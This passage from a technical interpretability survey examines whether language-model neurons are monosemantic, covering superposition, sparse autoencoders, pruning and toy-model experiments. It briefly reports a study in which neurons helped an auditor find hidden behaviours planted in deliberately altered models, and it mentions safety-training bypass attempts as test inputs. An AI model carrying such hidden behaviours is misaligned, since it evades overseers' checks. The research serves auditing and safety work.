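| Neuron poles | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, and for both dense and mixture-of-experts designs.

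The models, tools and criteria all changed between the 1.7 percent figure and the figure of about 90 percent, so the rise does not measure how much neurons have changed. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the observer considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses had looked unrelated to the Titanic because the tool covered only the preceding text, but Cammarata then noticed that the next word was "boat". In smaller samples studied more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

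Counting poles separately can also hide polysemantic neurons. A neuron could respond to Colorado at its positive pole and to contract law at its negative pole. Each pole would have one job, but the neuron would be polysemantic by the definition used here. This is the code x = f₁ − f₂ described earlier, which was the most common form of sharing in the toy models with moderately rare features. If every neuron worked this way, a count of poles would find no mixtures even though the layer stored twice as many features as it had neurons. To rule this out, the audits would have to report how often the two poles of a neuron have related jobs.

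### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested the claim in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLP blocks, called experts. A router activates a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word), and one shared expert is always active.

Their first experiment kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, where its behaviour is also easiest to describe. If weak activations had mattered more, a description of the strong ones would have missed much of what the neuron does.

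An average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues used "double-negative" activations to restore the pruned model's reasoning. In these activations, both readings of a gated neuron are negative, so their product is positive. Readings of −1 and −2, for example, give an activation of about 0.54. Some activations that look unimportant because they are small therefore seem to have a distinct function.

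Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They then traced circuits directly through neurons.

Neither result shows that each neuron has a single job, because a code in which features share neurons can be just as sparse. In the earlier toy network with ten features and five neurons, each feature activates only two neurons, so setting the other three to zero changes nothing when one feature is present. Yet every neuron responds to four features.

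### Grouping a neuron's functions

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits each neuron takes part in to find out how many jobs it has. For each strong activation, they identified which earlier neurons caused it and how it affected later neurons. They inferred a function from each of these subcircuits and clustered the subcircuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

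Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same computational mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. By contrast, *NeuronScope* (2026) treats polysemanticity as widespread in language models, breaks a neuron's activations into semantic components and clusters those by meaning. A neuron with several semantic modes in *NeuronScope* could have one computational mode under the method of Tigges and colleagues. Some of the disagreement about how many neurons are polysemantic may therefore come from what researchers choose to cluster.

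Clustering needs a comparison, because a method might find a few tidy groups in almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines. A random direction combines the activations of thousands of neurons, so it should take part in many unrelated circuits. If the clustering also gave it only one or two modes, we could learn little about neurons from a low number of modes.

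Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions, which a short description can capture.

### Predicting activations from a description

The most useful part of the study tests those descriptions on new text. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues then used the descriptions in three ways:

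- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
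- **Input synthesis.** Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description can get a high detection score. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so "American places" would separate most Colorado passages from it. Passages about Utah or Nevada would test a Colorado description better. False alarms also matter more when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge correctly classifies 95 percent of both the passages that make it fire and those that don't, only about 2 percent of the passages the judge flags in ordinary text will make the neuron fire.

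Simulation is harder to pass because the description must predict how strongly the neuron fires, and a wrong prediction harms the model's performance. Input synthesis shows that a description matches something that excites the neuron, but it can't rule out a second job, since text about one job could produce a record activation even if the neuron had another. Together the tests give good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what neurons do when strongly active, but weaker evidence that they cover everything neurons do.

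### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' outputs instead of the text that activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. This vector is the neuron's column of the decoder matrix D. They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

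One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", so its output has one meaning, though someone comparing the two texts might call it polysemantic because their subjects are unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention that name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output vector varies only in strength and sign, so a neuron that wrote two concepts at the same pole would write both whenever that pole was active. Looking for two concepts at once is therefore a sensible test of whether concepts share a neuron's output. The test would miss any concept that the J-lens could not show, and it would not count a neuron that added one concept at its positive pole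 and an unrelated one at its negative pole.

Shone and Dunlap also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were less localised. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the stream, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that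 researchers had deliberately altered.

The gap between single neurons and trained classifiers is consistent with either account. A classifier can combine many neurons, and a broad category such as harmful text probably involves many specific concepts. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, the category a researcher wanted to detect might not match any single neuron.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

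The pruning result came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The experiment allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose:

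| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8 percent figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18 percent. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

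The router may also make neurons look more selective. In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If an expert handles mostly legal text, its neurons will be active on few distinct kinds of token. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The same may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

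A larger model may have more specific neurons and use more of them on each token, so a rising number of neurons is consistent with each having one job. But the larger number makes complete explanations harder. If 2 to 4 percent of the neurons used by the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for the poles in Qwen3-32B, about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons would be unexplained for every token.

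Some critics therefore share little of the essay's optimism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as saying that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's estimate could be right even if most neurons are legible, because knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce one prediction.

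### The text used for the tests

The choice of text also limits what these studies can show. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability should help people anticipate how models behave in unfamiliar situations, where descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail. It proposes tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens that cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. A simple standard is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

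This objection matters especially for shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues found sharing most advantageous for rare features, which a small sample of text is also likely to miss. A feature that appears once in a million tokens occurs about 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 billion, but probably not at all in a sample of 100,000. If a neuron had one common job and several very rare ones, the smaller sample would make it look monosemantic. Looking only at the strongest activations could have the same effect if the rare jobs produced weaker activations.

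### Neurons that respond to a word in all its senses

Other errors make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures how much shared word forms, such as "bank", affect comparisons of neuron activity. It uses 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and compares pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
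|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | Most overlap in neuron activity | Second most |
| **Different word** | Third most | Least overlap |

This order held on average in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with one meaning. The study's "lexical contribution ratio" is the difference between these two values divided by the gap between the highest and lowest cells of the table, and it comes to 0.45.

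In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. It was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the raw word embeddings that enter the models. The study treats a higher ratio in the neurons than in the embeddings as a sign that the overlap does not simply come from the input, but the ratio in GPT-2's deeper layers is lower. A more natural reading is that the input identifies the word and the model gradually determines which sense is meant.

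Among neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. The dataset was built around ambiguous words, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. A correction for word detectors, which is conservative because it considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, removed the label from 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. Since the rest kept the label, shared words alone do not account for most of the measured polysemanticity.

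Individual neurons are also less clear-cut than the "bank" example suggests. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of word detectors responded about equally to both senses of their word. A classifier using these "sense-blind" neurons identified the word about 85 percent of the time, but one using randomly chosen neurons did about as well. Information about word identity is therefore spread widely rather than confined to a special group of neurons.

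The study found that 18 to 36 percent of active latents in sparse autoencoders were sense-blind too. One of these latents responded similarly to both senses of 232 ambiguous words and was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it cannot be detecting a single word form. It may ignore meaning for some other reason. The 18 to 36 percent therefore probably includes some latents that are not word detectors.

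### Legible neurons and superposition

If most neurons each had one coherent job, that would refute the claim that a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated features in each one. The more general claim that networks use superposition could still be true, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats it as separate.

In an overcomplete layer, neurons that each have one clear meaning could imply superposition. If each of the 3,072 neurons in one block of GPT-2 represented a different feature and later layers could read each of them separately, the block would write 3,072 features into a stream of 768 dimensions. Their directions could not all be perpendicular, and their average capacity would be at most 1/4. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, and if all 36,864 of its neurons represented different features in the same stream, the average capacity would be at most 1/48. Counting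 the blocks together is more reasonable given Shone and Dunlap's finding that output vectors keep their meaning across layers. The limit would be higher if many neurons contributed to the same feature, as when several of them add "John".

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models close to full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs it much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. This result supports the argument only if VPD finds nearly all the components.

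Superposition in the stream would still make circuits hard to read from weights. Turner, Wu and Batson point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that features must pass through the low-dimensional stream even if researchers have identified all of them perfectly. One can calculate the direct influence of neuron A on a later neuron B from the inner product of A's output vector and B's input weights. In 768 dimensions, the inner product of two random vectors of length 1 has a magnitude of about 0.036, so nearly every pair of neurons appears connected. Some of these connections can be large even though the two neurons are never active together. Turner and colleagues also regard neurons as polysemantic, but this problem would remain even if they were wrong about that.

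Legible neurons also need not limit the number of things a model can represent because neurons can work in combination. The toy code gives each of ten features its own pair of neurons, so four features share each neuron. If those four features are unrelated, the neuron is an arbitrary mixture, but if they have something in common, such as the colour red, the neuron has a coherent job and the same code is composition. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a model could store far more facts than it has neurons. The facts that Shone and Dunlap traced through many related neurons fit this description.

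The weights can therefore look alike in both cases. The two views differ on whether the features that share a neuron have a common property and whether later layers use that property.

### Separating coherent jobs from arbitrary ones

A blind comparison would reduce the influence of hindsight. For each neuron, a researcher could collect texts from different parts of its activation range and make decoys by combining texts from two unrelated neurons. Judges would try to tell the real collections from the decoys. If neurons combine features arbitrarily, judges should do no better than chance on neurons whose texts cover several subjects. inneratom-ai plans a simpler labelling study to check Cammarata's figure of 90 percent.

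A more decisive experiment would plant unrelated features in the training data by giving random pairs of words random continuations, so that neither word alone predicts what follows. There would be far more pairs than neurons, and no two pairs should have a meaning in common. After training, switching off single neurons would show which pairs each one supports. If the model learned many more pairs than it had neurons, and many neurons each supported pairs with no word in common, recursive generalization could not explain the sharing. If it learned only as many pairs as it had spare neurons, or learned the rest through neurons that each detected one word, the claim that networks avoid arbitrary mixtures would be much stronger. Changing how often the pairs appear would also test the prediction that rare features are the first to share neurons.

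## Does widening the hidden layer give each feature its own unit?

If features share units because there are too few units, adding more should end the sharing. The other explanations predict different results, so widening the layer tests them all. The results are easiest to interpret in artificial networks, where the experimenter knows the number of features, N.

### What each explanation predicts

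A hidden layer becomes overcomplete when its number of units, m, exceeds the input dimension, d, but no explanation implies that features stop sharing units at that point. With 512 features in 64 dimensions, a layer of 65 units is overcomplete and still has almost eight features per unit.

If features share units only because there are too few units, sharing should end once the number of hidden units, m, reaches the number of features, N. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally states that a code giving each concept its own unit needs at least as many units as concepts.

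If sharing is an accident of training, the number of shared units does not change abruptly when the hidden width m reaches the number of features N. The collision formula gives about N²/(4m) shared units, so doubling the width halves the number.

If the sparsity objective causes polysemanticity, an autoencoder may not run out of uses for extra latents. Suppose eight features are present and only four latents may be active. Latents for single features can reconstruct only half of the features, while latents for pairs can reconstruct all eight. There are 130,816 pairs among 512 features, so new latents can represent mixtures long after m has passed N. They can also represent fragments, which take over special cases from a more general latent.

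For 512 features, the predictions are:

| Units m | Shortage | Accident | Sparsity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | At least 256 features lack their own unit | Formula does not apply | Features without a latent join those they occur with |
| 512 | Sharing ends | About 50% of features share | Mixtures, if too few latents may be active |
| 1,024 | No sharing | About 25% share | Up to 512 extra latents for mixtures and fragments |
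| 4,096 | No sharing | About 6% share | Up to 3,584 extra latents for mixtures and fragments |

If most neurons already respond mainly to one feature, as Cammarata holds, widening the hidden layer should make those features more specific. It should have little effect on the number of neurons that mix unrelated features, because there would be few to begin with.

### A layer of variable width with known features

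In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) built a network whose width they could vary without changing the number of features or input dimensions. Each of 512 features is zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight features. A fixed random matrix P compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network tries to recover the original values:

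x = Pf, h = ReLU(Wx + b), f̂ = Dh

The hidden layer usually had 1,024 units. The network resembles an SAE, but its output is the list of feature values instead of a copy of x. The training target therefore identifies the features, which an SAE has to learn without labels. The loss is the squared error, normally without a sparsity penalty.

To score unit i, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone at strength 1 and recorded the unit's activity hᵢ(j) for each feature j:

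rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(j) / Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(j))

A unit that responds to one feature scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to four scores 1/4. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A unit counted as monosemantic if its score exceeded 0.999. The score doesn't account for combinations of features, so a unit can pass even if two or three other features together would activate it.

### Equal losses with very different units

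At a width of 1,024, networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. With the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each and five had two. The remaining four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. With low learning rates, many units responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what those networks compute.

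A shortage of units cannot explain why features shared units in the second kind of network, which had two units for every feature. Sharing did not lower the loss either. The number of monosemantic units barely changed once the loss had levelled off, so Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that the solutions lie in separate basins, with no path of equal loss between them.

Monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1, low enough that no unit was active, and let weight decay slowly raise them until units began to respond and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks that started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a comparable loss.

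The method also produced roughly one monosemantic unit per feature when the target was a second random projection of the features into 64 dimensions. This version is closer to an autoencoder because the target no longer lists the features one by one. In a third task, which required the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. For this task, a negative starting bias was not enough on its own, and training also needed a high learning rate or slow weight decay.

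### What happens as the layer widens

Jermyn and colleagues then varied the width from 16 units to more than 512. The loss fell until units outnumbered features and then almost stopped falling, as the shortage explanation predicts.

Jermyn and colleagues compared networks with and without the negative starting bias. With 16 to 128 hidden units, the two kinds had the same loss. With 256 to 512, the networks with the negative bias, which were more monosemantic, had slightly higher loss, and with more than 512 they had lower loss. The researchers took this as weak evidence that networks share units among features because they have too few.

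The number of monosemantic units kept rising with width, but their share of all units peaked at m = N. Beyond that point, the share can fall without units becoming more polysemantic. If each of 512 features had exactly one unit, at most half the units in a layer of 1,024 would be monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues also suspected that their widest networks needed more training. When some features were much rarer than others, monosemantic units kept appearing after the loss had levelled off, probably because the rarest features contribute so little to the loss.

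Some of the extra units went to features that already had one, which made the estimates of those features' strengths more accurate. With eight features present on average, random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions produce a typical interference of about 0.2 in each reading. A dedicated unit outputs zero for readings below about 0.4, which are probably interference. Because a ReLU has only one bend, the unit's output above that cutoff is a single straight line. A second unit adds another bend near 0.8, above which the combined output follows the true strength closely. A layer that already has one unit per feature can therefore still gain a little accuracy from more units.

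### What the remaining shared units compute

Even the most monosemantic networks had a small group of units that responded to most features. With 64 input dimensions, there were always 65 such units. There were 33 with 32 dimensions and 130 with 128.

Together these units perform an almost linear calculation, because their positive biases keep them on the straight part of the ReLU. Ignoring the ReLU and multiplying P by their incoming and outgoing weights gives a 512 × 512 matrix whose singular values are all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. At most 64 can be nonzero, because all the information passes through 64 numbers. The matrix copies the input features as closely as such a bottleneck allows.

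When one feature is present, the group adds between 0.09 and 0.16 times that feature's strength to the correct output. This is about what an orthogonal projection from 512 dimensions onto 64 would give. Each diagonal entry of the projection is the fraction of one feature's strength that the projection returns, and these entries average 64/512, or 0.125.

The small addition improves the estimate of weak features. A reading of 0.2 is probably interference, but it may be a real feature, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. A dedicated unit, however, returns exactly zero below its cutoff. Without the cutoff, it would respond to every feature whose direction overlaps positively with its weights, so it would no longer be monosemantic.

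Jermyn and colleagues explained why the group has about d units, but not why it always has slightly more. The likely reason is that their decoder has no bias. The group's positive biases add a constant to every output, and this constant has to cancel. For d = 64, passing on 64 independent numbers through 64 units requires linearly independent decoder columns, and no combination of such columns with positive weights sums to zero. A 65th unit makes the cancellation possible. By this argument, the group should have 33 units for 32 dimensions and 129 for 128 dimensions. They found 33 and 130.

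These units are shared because they perform one function for all features at once, which none of the explanations of sharing had predicted. The collision formula gives almost the same count, since 512²/(4 × 1,024) is 64, but it does not contain d, and the observed count roughly doubled each time d doubled. An accidental collision also leaves only two features on a unit, whereas these units respond to most of the 512.

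### When too many features are present at once

Adding units does not help if the input contains too little information to separate the features. Jermyn and colleagues kept the hidden layer at 1,024 units and made the features more frequent. The number of monosemantic units peaked at about 16 features per input, a quarter of the input dimension, then fell smoothly to almost none at about 128.

The typical interference grows from 0.2 with eight features present to 0.29 with 16 and 0.58 with 64. The average strength of a feature that is present is 0.5, so with 64 present, a cutoff can no longer separate real features from interference. The threshold that Guo and colleagues found for their networks, on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions for K active features, gives a similar result. If its unspecified constant is 1, it reaches 64 dimensions at about 20 active features, close to where the number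 of monosemantic units began to fall.

Monosemantic units also became scarcer when features were extremely rare, but in this case because the starting bias had mostly decayed before the network had seen enough examples to learn from. Slower decay and longer training restored many of these units.

### Sparse autoencoders on artificial data

An SAE with as many latents as features can still fail to find the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active at a time, matching the data. Three of the four designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in the "constant" version of the data, so the task was possible.

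These data are close to the limit on active features. For K = 20 and N = 3,200, K log(N/K) is about 101, just above the 100 dimensions available. The failures show that m = N is not sufficient, but not that SAEs would fail with sparser data.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports a similar failure with hierarchical features. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the full dictionary, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. None merged the features either, although the theory of the sparse-coding objective predicts merging. Few latents matched any feature well. Predictions about the best possible SAE may therefore be inaccurate for trained ones.

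SynthSAEBench does not yet test this on a larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs fewer latents than features because they think the same is true of SAEs on language models. Running the benchmark with 16,384 latents, one per feature, and then with more would help separate the effect of having too few latents from the effects of the sparsity limit and overlapping directions.

### Wider autoencoders on language models

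On language models, some kinds of mixing decrease as an SAE gets wider, while others increase. Hedging decreases, but Chanin and colleagues still found it at 65,536 latents, the greatest width they tested. They measured it by how far the existing decoder columns move when an SAE gains new latents, and width affected the result much more than the number of active latents did.

The simplest interpretation is that even 65,536 latents are too few for the features in Gemma 2 2B, but feature splitting could produce part of the effect. If a punctuation latent's decoder column averages over commas, full stops and question marks, and a new latent takes over the commas, the old column will move away from the comma direction. The measure would count this as hedging even if the SAE already had enough latents.

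Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, because a narrow SAE has too few latents to include the specific ones that stop general latents from firing where they should. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists splitting, absorption and composition as obstacles to scaling SAEs, and attributes them to training for sparse reconstruction.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs of two widths on the same model. For each concept in a labelled dataset, such as a part of speech, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation and measured the overlap between these sets. The sets for all four parts of speech shared about 38 percent of their units when the units were coordinates of the model's hidden state, and about 18 percent when they were latents of a 16,000-latent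 SAE. With 65,000 latents, the overlap was lower still on all five datasets, but it did not disappear.

They also scored how well a unit's range of activations separates the concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for complete separation. On news topics, the average score rose from 0.37 for the hidden state to 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for one four times as wide. On emotions, it rose from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45. Most of the improvement came from using an SAE at all rather than from widening it.

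The effect of width is uncertain in this comparison because the wider SAE was also sparser, with 93 active latents on average instead of 116. The number of active latents can matter more than width. In another experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one part of speech from the model without disturbing the others. The score was the loss of accuracy on the target minus the average loss on the rest. With their own method of suppression, the narrow SAE scored 0.22 with 116 active latents and 0.38 with 285, while the wide one scored 0.30 with 93.

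The separation score is also biased towards rare latents, because a latent scores 1 if it responds to only one concept in the sample. A latent that was active only once would do this by chance, and wider SAEs tend to have more rare latents. The concepts are also very broad, so a latent for capitalised words could respond to nouns, verbs and adjectives and still represent a single feature.

Two other studies suggest that widening the hidden layer has a limited benefit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found more monosemantic latents as the hidden width m rose from the input width d to 4d and 16d. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that adding latents helped separate word meanings only up to a limit.

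In language models, measured reconstruction error falls smoothly as the hidden layer widens. If N were a sharp threshold, we would expect the error to level off there, as it did in Jermyn and colleagues' network. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained fraction of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708/m^0.317, where m is the number of latents. This gives 31 percent at 16,384 latents and 25 percent at 131,072. The constant 0.186 is extrapolated beyond the measured widths, so it does not prove that a minimum error exists.

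Error can fall smoothly as width increases even when an SAE has too few latents, because features in text differ greatly in frequency. Each increase in width may add latents for slightly rarer features, with no width at which all features are suddenly covered. But extra latents can also lower the error without representing new features. Shi and colleagues point out that several latents can approximate one curved feature piece by piece. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers whether SAEs might use many of their latents this way, leaving fewer for rarer features.

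### Which prediction holds

The shortage explanation fits the results best when there are fewer units than features. Adding units lowers the loss and reduces hedging, and forcing units to be monosemantic can raise the loss slightly. The explanation is worse at predicting how many units are shared. With a negative starting bias, a large fraction of units in Jermyn and colleagues' networks were monosemantic even when m was below N.

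When m exceeds N and few features are present at a time, each feature can have its own unit, and this is at least as good as sharing units. Whether a network finds that solution depends on the learning rate and starting biases. This dependence supports the idea that sharing can be an accident of training, but the 1/m rule has direct support only from the small networks of Lecomte and colleagues. The shared units in Jermyn and colleagues' networks don't behave like pairs of colliding features. If the number of active features approaches d, features share units again, however wide the hidden layer is.

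The sparsity explanation fits SAEs with hierarchical features best. In small experiments with features that were correlated but not hierarchical, SAEs recovered all of them when they had enough latents and the right number could be active. The mixtures in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* appear when both the total number of latents and the number that can be active are limited. In one example, four concepts have to be represented by three latents, of which only two can be active. The dictionary starts nearly monosemantic and rotates into mixtures as the error falls. Even with more latents, training would still favor mixtures if only two could be active.

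For a language model, asking whether m exceeds N may be too simple. An SAE can have several latents for a common feature and none for a rare one, so it can show absorption and hedging at the same time. Measurements on Gemma 2 2B suggest that this happens, so widening the hidden layer alone is unlikely to fix both.

### Separating the explanations in a trained network

We don't have a complete list of a language model's features, but an experimenter could add known ones. The experimenter would record the activations of one layer, choose 2,000 random directions, and add each direction to the activations on known inputs. Some of these planted features would be common and others rare. Some pairs would usually occur together, some pairs would never occur together, and some features would occur only with a more general one. The experimenter would then train SAEs on the altered activations, repeatedly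 doubling the width from 4,096 to 262,144 latents, with several random seeds and a fixed number of active latents.

Because the experimenter can add planted features one at a time, the score rᵢ can identify latents that respond to several of them. Fragments need a different measure. In the first-letter tests that *Tree SAE* uses, a feature counts as split if adding another latent to a sparse probe raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. The same rule would work for planted features. The explanations predict different results:

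| Observation | Shortage | Accident | Sparsity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features without their own latent | The rarest | A random selection | Those that occur together |
| Retraining with a new seed | The same features are affected | Different features are affected | The same combinations return |
| Doubling the width | Rarer features gain latents | Sharing falls by about half | Mixtures and fragments persist or increase |
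| Allowing more active latents | Little change | Little change | Mixtures become rarer |
| Starting from the planted directions | Latents for rare features move to commoner ones | Latents stay in place | Latents move towards mixtures |

The last two rows matter most, because frequency and co-occurrence are hard to separate in the first three, since a common feature has more chances to occur with others. If latents that start in the right directions stay there, while randomly initialized latents end up shared between features at the same loss, the sharing is an accident of initialization. If the latents that start in the right directions leave them even though idle latents are available, the training objective must be the cause.

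This experiment would test the SAE but not the model's own neurons, since later layers do not use the planted directions. To test the neurons, one could train several small language models on text with the planted word pairs described earlier, varying only the width of their MLP blocks. In both cases, the width should count only units that are ever active, and training should continue well after the loss levels off. Otherwise, rare features that a wide layer has not yet learned could be mistaken for features that have to share units.

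## What can be concluded from reading an autoencoder's units

Interpretable latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are weaker evidence about the network itself than early work suggested. SAEs became popular because they seemed able to undo superposition by giving each feature its own latent. In the best-known early result, from 2023, Bricken and colleagues found about 4,000 latents for 512 neurons, and most were easier to interpret than the neurons. Later work has shown, however, that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions of the features. Even knowing those directions doesn't yet explain what the network does with them.

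### Six kinds of claim about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims a researcher might make about a feature. The table applies them to a latent that seems to represent French text.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence in the French example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A classifier that reads the activations beats one that ignores them |
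| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error | A linear readout is accurate enough |
| 3. Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction | The latent's decoder column points along the model's direction for French |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
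| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the latent's contribution stops the model from writing French, by the route described |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts results that researchers did not use to build it | It predicts what happens when a text switches language halfway |

Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. An SAE's output may preserve the model's behaviour even if none of its decoder columns lies along a feature. A classifier may detect French in the model's activations even if the model never uses those activations to detect French.

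### Why good reconstruction does not identify the features

Without a limit on latent activity, an SAE with twice as many latents as input dimensions can reconstruct any data exactly. For each coordinate, one latent represents the positive part and another the negative part, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for every number x. The same construction works with any other set of perpendicular axes, so the copying problem described at the start remains unless a sparsity rule excludes such codes.

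Cui and colleagues analysed an SAE whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights, with no biases and no L1 penalty. Let A be the matrix of feature directions. For features arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, their closed-form solution gives each feature a latent along its own direction, so the feature values f produce the code

h = ReLU(AᵀAf)

The activities in this code can be wrong even when the directions are right. In one example, three features 120 degrees apart in a plane have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents' activities are 0.3, 0 and 0.

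The reconstruction error reflects little of this mistake. If e = f − h is the list of errors in the feature values, the SAE's squared reconstruction error is ‖Ae‖², while the squared error in the features is ‖e‖². In the example, ‖Ae‖² is 0.03 and ‖e‖² is 0.50. Errors in several features can cancel in the reconstruction, and when there are more features than dimensions, some patterns of error cancel completely.

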